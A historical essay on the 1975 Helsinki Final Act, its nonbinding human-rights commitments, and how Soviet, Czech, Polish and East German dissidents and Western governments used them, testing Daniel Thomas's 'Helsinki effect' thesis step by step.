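# The Helsinki effect: whether nonbinding commitments can matter decades later, from the 1975 Final Act to AI summit declarations

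## What the Final Act said and what is claimed for it

The Helsinki Final Act is a political agreement that 35 states signed in Helsinki on 1 August 1975, at the end of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE). It covers borders, military manoeuvres, trade, travel and human rights, and is not legally binding. The Soviet Union and its allies signed it alongside the United States and Western Europe. Fifteen years later, communist rule in Eastern Europe was over. In 2001 the political scientist Daniel Thomas argued that the human-rights promises of 1975 had helped to end it, which he called the Helsinki effect. His claim bears on any promise between governments that is not meant to be enforceable, including the declarations on artificial intelligence issued at summits since 2023.

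In 1975 the frontier between the two halves of Europe ran roughly where Soviet and Western armies had met in 1945. The countries to the west were mostly democracies, many of them allied with the United States in NATO. Those to the east were one-party communist states, most of which belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. Germany was divided into two countries. The Soviet Union had absorbed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and had redrawn other borders by force. It first proposed a European security conference in 1954, and it wanted the West to use such a conference to accept those borders.

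The historian Sarah Snyder points out in *Jerry, Don't Go* (2009) that Moscow had already reached many of its goals through treaties with West Germany before the CSCE talks began. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, still thought the new text would add something. He told President Gerald Ford in April 1975 that it technically did little for the legal status of the borders but did more in practice, and "that is why the Soviet Union wants it", according to a memorandum in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the conference.

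The United States and Canada took part, as did thirty-three European states, including the neutral countries, Yugoslavia, the Holy See and Monaco. In Europe, only Albania and Andorra stayed away. The leaders signed in the alphabetical order of their countries' French names, which put Helmut Schmidt of West Germany and Erich Honecker of East Germany (both *Allemagne*) first. Diplomats sorted the subject matter into three "baskets". Basket I covered security, Basket II covered cooperation in economics, science, technology and the environment, and Basket III, "humanitarian and other fields", covered family contacts, information, culture and education.

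### The text

Basket I of the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* (1975) opens with ten principles: sovereign equality, no threat or use of force, inviolable frontiers, territorial integrity, peaceful settlement of disputes, non-intervention, human rights, self-determination of peoples, cooperation, and good faith in meeting obligations under international law.

Moscow got less on borders than it had asked for. Harold Russell, the leading member of the American delegation, reproduces a Soviet draft in *The Helsinki Declaration* (1976). Under that draft, the states would have treated existing frontiers as inviolable and made no territorial claims on each other. In the final version they agree not to assault or seize one another's territory, but they also agree, in Principle I, that frontiers can change "by peaceful means and by agreement". Under Principle IV they will not recognise the seizure of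 territory by force as legal.

Principle VI is the one a communist government could invoke against foreign criticism. In it, the states undertake to refrain from any intervention, direct or indirect, in matters within another state's domestic jurisdiction. The paragraphs that follow name armed intervention, political or economic coercion, and help for terrorists or for people trying to overthrow a government by violence. They do not mention speeches or published reports about another country's prisoners, but the opening sentence is broad enough for a government to claim that it covers those too. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, stressed nonintervention the day before the signing, telling the conference that no one should try to dictate to other peoples how they manage their internal affairs. Russell records that some observers, among them the British prime minister Harold Wilson, thought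 Brezhnev might be giving up the Soviet claim to a right to intervene in allied countries, while others took the speech as a warning to the West against pushing too hard on Basket III.

In Principle VII the same states undertake to respect human rights and fundamental freedoms, "including the freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief". They promise members of national minorities equality before the law. They agree to act in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and to fulfil their obligations under other agreements that bind them, such as the UN human-rights covenants. They also accept that each person is entitled "to know and act upon his rights and duties" in the field of human rights. Most of the ten principles concern what states may do to one another, but this commitment is about individuals. A citizen who read it could reasonably conclude that the government had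 agreed to let people compare its conduct with its promises.

The drafters wrote that all ten principles would apply "equally and unreservedly" and that each should be interpreted in the light of the others, so neither non-intervention (Principle VI) nor human rights (Principle VII) ranked above the other. LeBlanc (2002), reviewing *The Helsinki Effect*, describes these two principles as apparently contradictory. A government that resented foreign criticism could cite Principle VI against critics who cited Principle VII.

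Basket III uses softer language but makes more specific commitments. The states "make it their aim" to ease movement and contacts, and they will take measures "which they consider appropriate". For families separated by a border, however, they agree to deal with applications as quickly as possible and lower the fees to a moderate level. Anyone refused may reapply, will get a fresh decision at reasonably short intervals, and pays for the new application only if it succeeds. Applying does not change the rights of applicants or their relatives, which matters wherever people could lose their jobs for asking to leave. Similar provisions cover short family visits (with priority for serious illness or death) and marriages between citizens of different states. For travel in general, the states declare only an intention to simplify exit and entry "gradually".

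On information, the CSCE states say they will encourage more imports of foreign newspapers, more places to buy them and better access to them in libraries. They note the growth of radio broadcasting and hope it will continue. Foreign journalists are to receive visas within a reasonable time, and a government that expels one has to give its reasons. The weakly worded basket was easier to monitor in one respect. Freedom of conscience is hard to measure, but anyone with the file can see how many months an exit application took, what it cost and how often the authorities refused it.

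Near the end of the Final Act, each state undertakes to publish the text and make it known "as widely as possible". Governments that censored their own press agreed to circulate a list of freedoms their citizens did not have. The states also agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 for a "thorough exchange of views" on how they were carrying out the text, and to decide there how to hold further meetings. The conference's rules of procedure carried over and required consensus. Any state could therefore block a decision, so a follow-up meeting could not condemn a government without its consent. But the meeting did give states a known date on which to raise another state's record with its representatives in the room.

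### What "nonbinding" means

Whether an international agreement is legally binding depends on what the parties intended. The signatories of the Final Act indicated their intention indirectly, in a clause about Finland sending the text to the UN Secretary-General. The clause describes the text as "not eligible for registration under Article 102" of the UN Charter. Article 102 requires UN members to register every treaty and international agreement they make, so a document that is not eligible is presumably neither. Finland's covering letter, which the major governments had negotiated, made this inference explicit.

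The Final Act states its legal status indirectly because the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected to a plain statement that it was not a treaty, the international lawyer Oscar Schachter reports in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977). He found no evidence that any signatory disagreed on the substance. The section on military confidence-building, which included advance notice of large manoeuvres, said that states "will" do various things. According to Russell, the US delegation put on record that it did not regard even this section as legally binding, and no delegation objected. The UN Secretary-General, Kurt Waldheim, told the assembled leaders that the Final Act was not legally binding on any government and provided no means of enforcement.

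The title "Final Act" does not show whether the document is legally binding, since other conferences have produced binding final acts, including a 1963 one on radio frequencies. Vague wording is little better as evidence. Schachter observes that many undoubted treaties, especially on friendship and cultural cooperation, consist of broad aims, while governments sometimes make precise promises that both sides understand are not law. His example is the "gentlemen's agreement" of 1908, in which Japan agreed to curb the emigration of labourers to the United States. It was probably not binding, but both governments observed it for nearly two decades, until Congress passed a discriminatory immigration law in 1924.

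According to Schachter, a state that breaks a nonbinding agreement owes no reparation and cannot be taken to court. He insists that this lack of legal remedies does not free a state to break the agreement or act as though it did not exist. Kissinger had drawn the same distinction in 1975, when he told a Senate committee that American undertakings in the Sinai were not binding commitments but did engage the country's good faith.

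Schachter divides the remaining obligation into an internal and an external side. Internally, the promise works as an instruction to a state's own officials, who ought to change laws and practices that conflict with it. Externally, it entitles every other party to make representations about the state's conduct. This holds even for subjects that used to be purely domestic, because a state that enters a pact on a matter has presumably accepted that the matter is no longer its business alone. If he is right, Principle VI gave much less protection than it seemed to. It would be hard to accuse a foreign minister of intervention for complaining in Belgrade about a prisoner in Moscow, since the minister would be holding a fellow signatory to its word.

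But a nonbinding agreement can lapse if the parties ignore it on a large enough scale, and complaints about breaches help keep it alive. Schachter was describing what governments may fairly expect of each other, and he wrote that whether they generally keep such promises was a matter for empirical research. In a footnote he mentioned "indications" that monitoring of the Final Act had already helped to change policy in some signatory states. He named no state or policy, so the remark is interesting mainly because it dates from less than two years after the signing.

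### The reaction in 1975

Few Americans expected anything like this. Ronald Reagan, who was about to challenge Ford for the Republican presidential nomination, said Ford's trip to Helsinki had put "our stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations". Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, called the agreement one-sided, and George Ball, a senior diplomat of the 1960s, called it a defeat for the West. William Safire of the *New York Times* likened it to Yalta, the wartime conference at which, as many saw it, Britain and America had abandoned Eastern Europe to Stalin. An editorial in the same paper, which the historian Michael Cotey Morgan cites, said the Helsinki conference "should not have happened". Looking back after fifty years, the think tank CEPA describes the bargain in crude terms as Western recognition of the Soviet empire's frontiers in return for unenforceable promises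 on human rights.

Organisations of Americans with roots in Eastern Europe felt this most strongly. The Polish American Congress and the Baltic World Conference wrote to Ford to oppose the agreement, and some community leaders also compared it to Yalta. In a sample of White House mail that Snyder cites, 558 letters opposed the agreement and 32 supported it.

Ford met some of these groups the day before he left for Europe and described two charges against the conference (Ford, 1975, *Text of Remarks at a Meeting With Representatives of Americans of Eastern European Background*). Some critics feared that it would put a seal of approval on Soviet control. Others thought it meaningless, because nobody could enforce it. These charges are in tension, because if an unenforceable signature could give Eastern Europe away, it could presumably also commit Moscow on human rights. A critic could still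 hold both views consistently by pointing out that the Soviet army already enforced the borders, while no one enforced the rights.

Many critics wrongly believed that the Final Act formally recognised the annexation of the Baltic states, and Ford told the groups that it did not. Russell blames the confusion partly on timing, since the public could not read the sixty-page text until a week before the signing. The administration made matters worse. The State Department played the conference down, fearing that enthusiasm would bring pressure to withdraw American troops from Europe. Then Ford dropped a sentence about the Baltic states from his departure speech after Kissinger objected that it insulted the Soviets, but reporters already had the advance text. According to Snyder, the row continued during the president's trip to Europe.

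Ford made a modest case for signing. He argued that the West was giving up nothing, because it already did what the text required, while the communist leaders were making a public commitment that would serve as a "yardstick". If it all failed, he said, Europe would be no worse off. A *Los Angeles Times* editorial that July reported a similar view, that the Soviet Union could not ignore the new code of conduct without someone calling it to account. Two other newspapers compared the Final Act to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war about a decade before the Second World War. The comparison was a fair criticism of paper promises, but the pact had failed despite being a legally binding treaty.

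Opinion of the Final Act later became more favorable. Robert Gates, who served on Ford's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that the CSCE had provided the spark for widespread resistance to communist authority. By 1989, Ford was crediting the accords with a major part in the revolts in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* argues that the recognition of borders turned out to be pro forma, while the human-rights commitments lasted. Ford had an obvious interest in this version, and officials in Washington were not well placed to know what moved dissidents in Prague. Such testimony shows that the Final Act's reputation changed, but it is weak evidence of the Act's effects.

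### Thomas's thesis, step by step

Thomas (2001) makes the serious case for the Final Act's influence in *The Helsinki Effect*. In his publisher's words, he contends that its human-rights norms (shared standards of how governments ought to behave) "contributed directly to the demise of communism in the former East bloc". He argues that the Final Act changed the agenda between East and West and gave opposition forces a common platform around which to mobilise, and that the norms thereby undermined the viability of one-party rule. Thomas does not play down other causes. He claims that the norms contributed significantly, so his argument could survive proof that economic decline contributed more, but not proof that events would have taken the same course at the same time without the Final Act.

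The argument has several steps, and each needs its own evidence. First, a text gives rise to monitors, people who record breaches of it and publish what they find. Outside sponsors (foreign governments, legislatures and organisations) then take up the findings. The government under pressure cannot renounce its promise. Reformers within the ruling party then use the promise, and the system collapses.

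The Final Act produced monitors only if some people started monitoring, or did more of it, because of the text. The case would be stronger if groups formed soon after August 1975, organized their reports by the Act's principles and baskets, and timed them for the follow-up meetings. Quoting the Act is weak evidence on its own, since dissidents will cite whatever document is available. The claim fails if the same people were already doing the same work, to the same effect, by invoking the UN covenants or their own country's constitution.

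If the monitors influenced sponsors, there should be documents that show it, such as a report written in Moscow that was later used in a congressional hearing, or a prisoner's name that appeared in a group's bulletin and then in a diplomat's speech. Western governments might instead have relied on their embassies for information and acted for reasons of domestic politics. In that case, the pressure was real but the monitors contributed little to it.

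It is harder to establish whether a government could renounce its promise, because a state that stays in an agreement may be unable to leave or may simply see no harm in staying. Arrests do not settle the question, since a regime can jail people for quoting a promise and still not dare to disown it. The best evidence would be the regime's own records showing that leaders considered leaving, weighed what they would lose and stayed, or that they let someone emigrate because a review meeting was near. Records showing that leaders never stopped treating the human-rights provisions as harmless would refute this step in the argument.

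Timing matters most for the reformers, because an official who already wanted change for economic reasons might mention Helsinki afterwards to make it respectable. The Final Act counts as a cause only if it altered what reformers did, when they did it, or how many reluctant colleagues they could win over. A party document in which someone wins an argument by pointing to the commitment would be strong evidence that it did. It would count against the claim if reformers had already justified a reform on other grounds and added Helsinki for the press release.

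The common platform in Thomas's argument could also work more directly, without foreign sponsors or party reformers. Opposition groups gather around the text, grow, and confront the government themselves. This could happen even if the middle of the chain failed, so refuting the diplomatic half of the story would not be enough to refute Thomas.

Either route has to lead to the collapse, and the natural test is to compare countries. If communist governments fell within the same few months regardless of how active monitors had been, then a common cause, such as a Soviet decision not to send troops, probably explains most of the timing, and the Final Act affected the timing only so far as it influenced that decision. It might still have shaped how each government fell. Where monitors had been active for a decade, there may have been people whom the public trusted and with whom a failing government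 could negotiate. If such people were absent elsewhere, that would be evidence for Thomas's argument even if every government fell in the same season.

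## How dissidents used the text

Soviet newspapers printed the full Final Act in August 1975, as the signatories had promised to do. Until then the government had told its citizens almost nothing about its international human-rights obligations and published the relevant documents only in special editions with tiny print runs. Lyudmila Alexeyeva (1984), in *The Human Rights Movement During Detente*, recalls that the humanitarian articles stunned ordinary readers, some of whom began to cite them to officials who had turned down their requests. She suspects that the leadership allowed publication because it wanted to boast of its success, and because the KGB, the security police, thought it had already finished off the human-rights movement.

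Most activists thought the Final Act was a step backwards from the Universal Declaration and the two UN covenants. Yuri Orlov, a physicist, saw more value in it. He had lost his job in 1956 for appealing to the government, worked in Armenia for fifteen years, returned to Moscow, and lost his job again after writing to Brezhnev in 1973. He concluded that Soviet leaders would listen to their own citizens only through intermediaries abroad.

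Westerners had protested before about individual victims, but according to Alexeyeva, nobody in the West had asked the Soviet leaders to observe human rights in general. The Final Act tied human rights to peace between states, so Orlov argued that any signatory could properly press another over a breach. He wanted to supply the evidence of breaches. A year later, the lawyer Schachter made much the same argument as Orlov about nonbinding agreements.

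### The Moscow group at work

On 12 May 1976, at a press conference that the physicist Andrei Sakharov had called, Orlov announced a group to promote observance of the Helsinki accords in the USSR. The eleven founders gave out their names and addresses. Among the founders were Alexeyeva, the former general Petro Grigorenko, and Sakharov's wife, Yelena Bonner. Anatoly Shcharansky and Vitaly Rubin came from the movement for Jewish emigration, which had never before joined an independent public group. The founders promised to collect complaints, write them up and inform the governments that had signed the accords. They chose the word "promote" to show that they were loyal citizens who would cooperate if the authorities took their own promises seriously.

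*A Thematic Survey of the Documents of the Moscow Helsinki Group* (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, 1981) describes the group's methods. Congressional staff wrote it from materials that Alexeyeva supplied after she emigrated in 1977, so its account of the group's care and accuracy is the group's own.

The founders had meant to rely on written statements, but they accepted oral ones too. Letters were rare. Some people telephoned from other cities to report an arrest or a house search, until the authorities cut off almost every member's line. The group called those who came in person "messengers". Most were workers, peasants or minor officials. One of them, Ivan Kareysha, came from a village in the Vitebsk region because his collective farm had expelled him for complaining about the local authorities. Other messengers spoke for whole peoples. Leaders of the Meskhi, Muslims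 whom Stalin had deported from southern Georgia in 1944, brought lists signed by 1,100 heads of household who were asking for help to return home.

The group could check violations most easily when officials had recorded them. For a report on Baptists who had lost custody of their children for teaching them religion, it had the court judgments. For another on prison conditions, former prisoners had worked out the unpublished rules on rations from camp administrators' replies to complaints about the food. When there was no written record, someone had to travel, as when two people went to Pentecostal communities in the northern Caucasus and on the Pacific coast.

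Alexeyeva went to Vilnius, where a school had expelled seven boys in their final year. She introduced herself to Lithuania's education minister as a member of the Moscow group. He agreed to see her, evidently because he did not listen to foreign radio and had never heard of the group. He told her the boys had behaved like hooligans and that the school would have a record of the teachers' vote. At the school, an administrator claimed the secretary had taken the record home to copy. The boys said that a KGB lieutenant and a police captain had asked them about going to church and about visiting Viktoras Petkus, a Catholic activist. The officers had threatened to keep them out of higher education unless they gave evidence against him. In its report, the group wrote only that there was reason to think the KGB had ordered the expulsions.

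Some reports rested on one person's word, for example about a beating in prison. The group often asked the CSCE states to set up an international commission to examine its material.

Members at first sent their reports by registered post. They had no other way of copying them, so they typed 35 copies of each and sent one to Brezhnev's office and the rest to embassies in Moscow. They did this with six reports. Brezhnev's office returned all six receipts, but none of the embassy copies arrived. (The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe puts the lost envelopes at 240, although six mailings to 34 embassies would make 204.) The members then turned to Western correspondents and to people who could reach an ambassador. By August 1976, Peter Reddaway was describing the group's findings on divided families, blocked letters and prisons to newspaper readers abroad in *Russians still block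 mail, telephones*.

The reports came back into the country by radio. Alexeyeva writes that millions of Soviet citizens learned from foreign broadcasts that the state was taking children from Baptist and Adventist parents. Some listeners then travelled thousands of miles to bring the monitors their own evidence, according to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Reports of Helsinki Accord Monitors in the Soviet Union* (1978). From exile, Alexeyeva presented human-rights programmes on Radio Liberty and Voice of America (Iofe Foundation, *Alekseeva Lyudmila Mikhailovna*). Radio Liberty was already working with samizdat (uncensored writing that people copied and passed on privately) before the Final Act. Corti's *Samizdat 1968* (2018) dates its special samizdat unit to 1968, when the station also launched a programme of readings of complete documents.

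Orlov's group produced 26 reports before the Belgrade meeting and 195 in all. Their subjects match the Final Act quite closely, but this is partly because Alexeyeva and the commission's staff sorted them under the Act's headings afterwards. The timing is better evidence that the text shaped the work. The group appeared nine months after the signing, took its name from the agreement and aimed its reports at a meeting the agreement had scheduled.

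### Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia

Ukrainian activists announced their own group on 9 November 1976. Lithuanians followed on 1 December, Georgians on 14 January 1977 and Armenians on 1 April, according to Alexeyeva. Most of the members came from national movements, and in Ukraine, Lithuania and Armenia these groups were the first independent civic associations to operate openly.

The other Helsinki groups were separate from the Moscow group but relied on it to reach foreign journalists and diplomats. Kiev had almost no Western journalists and no diplomats able to receive a report, so the Moscow group offered to pass on the Ukrainians' information. The Ukrainian members also faced more violence. On their group's first day, assailants attacked the apartment of its leader, the writer Mykola Rudenko, and wounded another member, Oksana Meshko.

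Specialised bodies grew up around the Moscow group. A Christian committee took up the cases of believers of every denomination. A working commission on psychiatry, founded in January 1977, investigated the confinement of sane people in mental hospitals. In the autumn of 1978, the Helsinki groups in the five republics had just over fifty members in total, in a country of about 260 million people.

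### What the KGB feared

The KGB usually dealt with such people by warning them. In a report of 31 October 1975, its chairman Yuri Andropov (1975) wrote that from 1967 to 1974 the state had prosecuted one person for every 25 who received "prophylactic" treatment, typically an official talk about the consequences of continuing. For the gravest political offences, such as anti-Soviet agitation, the ratio was one to 96.

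On 29 December the KGB (1975) told the party's Central Committee that it had given prophylactic treatment to 63,108 people in 1971–74 and had broken up 1,839 "anti-Soviet groups" at an early stage by this method alone. Courts had convicted 1,583 people of anti-Soviet agitation or of defaming the Soviet system since 1967, less than half the number convicted of agitation in the nine years before. Labour camps and colonies held 860 people for especially grave crimes against the state. The National Security Archive (2016), a research institute in Washington, gives 860 as the number of political prisoners, but this is not quite accurate, because only 261 of them were held for anti-Soviet agitation and the total leaves out anyone in a psychiatric hospital.

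The archive also describes this report as a response to the pressure that followed Helsinki, but Andropov did not mention the Final Act in it. He was answering the French and Italian communist parties, which had begun to defend Soviet dissidents in public. He argued that the kind of tolerance they recommended would help the enemies of socialism create a "legal opposition", and that any concession would lead to further demands. He promised to stop dissidents from working "from legal positions" as well as underground. Anatoly Chernyaev (1976), then an official on the Central Committee staff, wrote in *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1976* that he suspected the real purpose was to justify continuing the arrests despite protests from détente partners. The same suspicion should apply to the KGB's later papers, because an agency asking for a free hand has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

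The KGB's *About the Hostile Actions of the So-called Group for Assistance of Implementation* (15 November 1976) told the Central Committee that Orlov's group wanted to cast doubt on the sincerity of Soviet efforts to carry out the Final Act, and so put pressure on the government over Basket III. Andropov noted that Orlov had asked a US embassy official to have Washington recognise the group and use its information at Belgrade. Orlov, he added, was counting on Western opinion and was not seeking support among the Soviet people. Andropov expressed fear for Moscow's reputation with the other signatories, but nothing in the memorandum suggests that he expected a mass movement.

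The tone was sharper by 5 January 1977, when Andropov and Rudenko (1977), in *About measures to end the hostile activity*, told the leadership that the groups in Moscow, Ukraine and Lithuania were inflicting "serious political damage" on the state. (This Rudenko was the prosecutor general, not the Ukrainian poet of the same surname, whose home his office had just searched.) Investigators had searched the homes of eight people and seized archives and drafts, along with some weapons, foreign currency and pornography. One of them, Oleksiy Tykhy, later said that an old rifle found in his home had been planted. The two officials wrote that they were preparing further measures.

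If these papers are a fair sample, the signing of the Final Act did not worry the KGB much until a dozen people started sending reports about it to foreigners.

### Arrests

Police arrested Alexander Ginzburg on 3 February 1977, Mykola Rudenko and Tykhy two days later, Orlov on 10 February and Shcharansky on 15 March. In May 1978 a Moscow court convicted Orlov of anti-Soviet agitation and sentenced him to seven years in a strict-regime labour camp and five of internal exile. The Russian republic's supreme court annulled Orlov's conviction in 1990. Tykhy got ten years of camp and five of exile, and Shcharansky, also convicted of treason, got thirteen years in prison and camp. Prosecutors charged some members with ordinary crimes. Malva Landa was accused of arson over a fire in her own apartment, and Feliks Serebrov was charged over irregularities in his employment papers. By November 1978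 the authorities had imprisoned or exiled twenty members of the groups, but others kept joining, and only the Georgian group collapsed.

The government sometimes delayed awkward announcements until a diplomatic meeting had ended, but it did not hold off on arrests. It stripped Grigorenko and the Lithuanian poet Tomas Venclova of their citizenship while they were abroad. It kept quiet about Grigorenko until the Belgrade meeting had closed, nearly a month after the decree took effect, and about Venclova until the preparatory meeting had ended. But it had arrested Orlov and other leaders of the Moscow group a few months before Belgrade, and it arrested Serebrov again during the next review meeting, in Madrid.

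The worst came later. The number of arrests and the length of sentences rose sharply in 1979 and peaked in 1983, according to the National Security Archive. In September 1982 Bonner announced that the Moscow group was ending its work. Apart from her, only two members in Moscow were still free, and one of them, the 75-year-old lawyer Sofya Kalistratova, was facing prosecution. (Activists revived the group in 1989, and a Moscow court closed it in 2023.)

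Two assessments from the mid-1980s are especially useful because they were written before the outcome was known. Alexeyeva wrote that the government had to choose between prestige in the West and control over its citizens, and chose control. In her view, the groups had not softened repression. The CIA's *Soviet Dissent and Its Repression Since The 1975 Helsinki Accords* (1985) agreed. It concluded that the signing had "inspired" an upsurge in dissent, and that repression had grown largely in response. Open human-rights activity and nationalist dissent had been "effectively repressed", and the rights movement had little prospect of recovery under the conditions of the time. The analysts expected more from religious and nationalist dissidents, whose networks were diffuse and harder to control. The CIA therefore thought that the Final Act had produced monitors, as Thomas claims, but that the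 government had defeated them within ten years.

### Prague, Warsaw and East Germany

Czech dissidents acted before Orlov did. H. Gordon Skilling notes in *Socialism and Human Rights* that on 8 November 1975, three months after the signing, three prominent dissenters appealed to the government to carry out both the Final Act and the UN covenants. A much larger protest came at the turn of 1976–77. The arrest of members of a rock band, the Plastic People of the Universe, had brought together writers, philosophers and former communist politicians, who drafted a declaration called Charter 77. Between 240 and 300 people signed the first version. Police stopped the playwright Václav Havel and two others on their way to deliver it to parliament, but Western newspapers already had the text.

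Charter 77 opens by invoking two UN covenants, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, although people often remember it as an appeal to the Final Act. RFE/RL's *Text of Charter 77* states that Czechoslovakia signed the covenants in 1968, that they "were confirmed at Helsinki in 1975", and that they came into force on 23 March 1976. According to the Charter, citizens had these rights, and the state had a duty to respect them, from that date. The government published the covenants in October 1976. In Eurozine's *How the Helsinki Final Act changed my life* (2025), the Slovak journalist Martin Šimečka recalls that the Charter accused the regime of ignoring what it had promised in Helsinki, and he identifies the text published in the official Collection of Laws of 13 October 1976 as the Helsinki Accords.

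The letter that Charter 77 sent to the Federal Assembly also puts the covenants first and says the Final Act has "solemnly confirmed" their relevance. A later passage of the declaration, which the encyclopaedia article *Charter 77* reproduces, lists the covenants, the Final Act and "numerous other international documents" together. The declaration also denies that the Charter is a basis for opposition politics, a sensible precaution in a country where organised opposition was illegal.

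This matters for the Helsinki effect because the covenants are treaties, so the most famous dissident document of the period rests mainly on binding law, with a nonbinding text in support. A defender of Thomas could reply that the Final Act may have helped to put that law in place, since the Federal Assembly ratified the covenants only in November 1975, seven years after they were signed and three months after Helsinki. The timing is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it.

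The regime reacted much as the Soviet one had. Havel spent four years in prison, and the philosopher Jan Patočka died after a long police interrogation. Officials organised meetings across the country where, according to Šimečka, hundreds of thousands of people condemned a text that the vast majority had not read. Many Czechoslovaks first heard of the Charter through this campaign, but only about 1,900 people had signed it by the time the regime fell. In October 1977 a group of Moscow activists, some of them from the Helsinki group or its offshoots, declared solidarity with Havel and three others on trial in Prague.

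Helsinki mattered least in Poland. In June 1976 the government announced steep increases in food prices, and workers went on strike in Radom, at the Ursus tractor factory near Warsaw and elsewhere. Police beat strikers, managers sacked them and courts jailed them. In September a group of intellectuals founded the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR) to find lawyers for the workers and money for their families. Alexeyeva counts KOR among the associations that appealed to national constitutions and international agreements. Those appeals gave KOR a respectable vocabulary, and Western attention may have protected some of its members. But its purpose came from the strikes, and it is hard to imagine Polish intellectuals ignoring the beatings even if the Helsinki conference had never met.

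East Germans mostly used the Final Act individually, by quoting it in their applications to move to West Germany. Applicants needed only the text and a willingness to risk their careers, not an organisation or a foreign correspondent. In 1984 the authorities let about 35,000 people leave, more than four times as many as the year before. They seem to have hoped to get rid of the most determined applicants. But the neighbours of those who left concluded that applying worked, and by the summer of 1989 more than 100,000 people had applications pending.

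The applicants' letters show that people used the Final Act, but not why East Germany approved their applications. West Germany had been paying for the release of East German political prisoners since the 1960s, and in 1983 it guaranteed a bank loan of a billion marks to East Germany. East Germany was short of hard currency, so it had reasons to let people leave that were unrelated to Basket III. But even if money explains the approvals, the Final Act may have led more people to apply.

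### Dissent before 1975

The Soviet human-rights movement predated the Final Act. From 1965, a few dozen people gathered every 5 December, Constitution Day, at the Pushkin monument in Moscow, took off their hats and kept silent for a few minutes. The *Chronicle of Current Events*, a typed bulletin of arrests, trials and searches, began in 1968. In May 1969 fifteen people formed the Initiative Group for the Defence of Human Rights, which documented abuses and wrote to the United Nations five times that year. Sakharov and others set up a human-rights committee in 1970, and a Soviet section of Amnesty International followed. In a memorandum of November 1976, the KGB began with these groups and treated Orlov's as the next in the series.

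Many of the people were the same too. Orlov, Landa and Alexeyeva had all supported the Initiative Group's last statements. According to Amnesty International, Mykola Rudenko was arrested in April 1975, three months before the Final Act was signed and over a year before he founded the Ukrainian Helsinki group. Alexeyeva had good reason to praise the Helsinki groups, but she attributes their sudden strength to ten years of earlier work.

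Foreign pressure had also worked before the Final Act. After protests in the West, the authorities released the poet Joseph Brodsky and the writer Andrei Sinyavsky early and lifted death sentences on a group of would-be hijackers. Even the clearest successes of the Helsinki years drew on earlier work. The commission on psychiatry got several people out of hospital soon after its founding, and in 1977 an international congress of psychiatrists condemned Soviet abuses after examining the commission's evidence. Alexeyeva credits twenty years of effort, including the case histories that Vladimir Bukovsky had smuggled abroad, and the support of Western opinion.

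The text does seem to have given the monitors some time. Four of the Initiative Group's fifteen members were arrested within about four months. A KGB officer warned Orlov three days after his announcement, but nobody in his group was arrested for nearly nine months, during which it held press conferences and received visitors from all over the country. Alexeyeva argues that arresting people for monitoring the Helsinki agreement would have flagrantly breached it, at a time when Soviet leaders still hoped to gain a lot from it. The CIA analysts also thought the regime was slow to respond. Détente would probably have made it cautious anyway, so the Final Act deserves only part of the credit for the delay. Still, the Ukrainian, Lithuanian and Georgian groups formed during those months.

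The Final Act also gave people who distrusted each other something to agree on. Alexeyeva compares the petitions of 1968 with the protests against the arrests of 1977–78, which drew a similar number of signatures. In 1968, 70 percent of the signers lived in Moscow, and most were liberal intellectuals who stopped signing once the authorities threatened their livelihoods. Ten years later, only 27 percent were Muscovites, and many of the rest were long-standing national or religious activists from places where signing was far more dangerous. Pentecostals, Lithuanian Catholics and Jews hoping to emigrate had little in common politically, but each could find a relevant passage in the same document. The Moscow activists had been building contacts with some of these movements since before 1975, so the Final Act sped up a coalition that was already forming.

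The covenants might have served as the common text instead. They came into force seven weeks before Orlov's press conference, they are more precise than the Final Act, and they bind the states that ratify them. The Moscow group also used them, for instance to argue that the Soviet Union needed a published law on emigration. But the United Nations never answered the Initiative Group's letters, and Alexeyeva complains that no international body had ever tried to check whether Moscow was meeting its obligations. The Final Act gave dissidents 34 other signatory governments to appeal to, and the signatories were due to meet in Belgrade in 1977.

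## How foreign governments and review meetings kept up the pressure

Orlov wanted Soviet citizens to reach their own leaders through intermediaries abroad. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this route the boomerang pattern. According to the summary in E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar*, activists whose own government blocks them turn to organisations in other countries. Those organisations then persuade foreign governments or international institutions to press that government.

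The case of the Vilnius schoolboys, whom officers had pressed for evidence against Viktoras Petkus, followed most of this route. After the Moscow group reported on it, Alexeyeva emigrated and gave the group's papers to the staff of the US Congress's new Helsinki Commission. Petkus, meanwhile, had joined the Lithuanian Helsinki group, and a Soviet court convicted him in 1978. At the Madrid follow-up meeting of 1980–83, the American delegation, which included commission members, cited him by name. The commission's *The Madrid CSCE Review Meeting* (1983), published two months after the meeting closed, still lists Petkus as imprisoned but does not list the schoolboys.

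At Madrid, the Americans also named two families of Siberian Pentecostals, the Vashchenkos and the Chmykhalovs, and in 1983 the Soviet authorities let them emigrate. But some of them had rushed into the US embassy in Moscow in 1978 and lived there for nearly five years, so the US government had a practical reason to settle their case that it did not have for Petkus.

### Washington becomes a sponsor

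Millicent Fenwick, a 65-year-old first-term Republican congresswoman from New Jersey, visited the Soviet Union a week or two after the signing. Dissenters and Jewish activists in Moscow told her that Americans should press hard for the Final Act to be carried out. According to the Helsinki Commission's *Belgrade Followup Meeting to the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1978), this hopeful view was new to US politicians, many of whom had dismissed the agreement as a marginal bargain. Annie Lentz, in a history for the same commission, writes that Fenwick was particularly affected by the case of Lelia Ruitburd, whose husband and son had been trying to emigrate when police arrested them at an airport.

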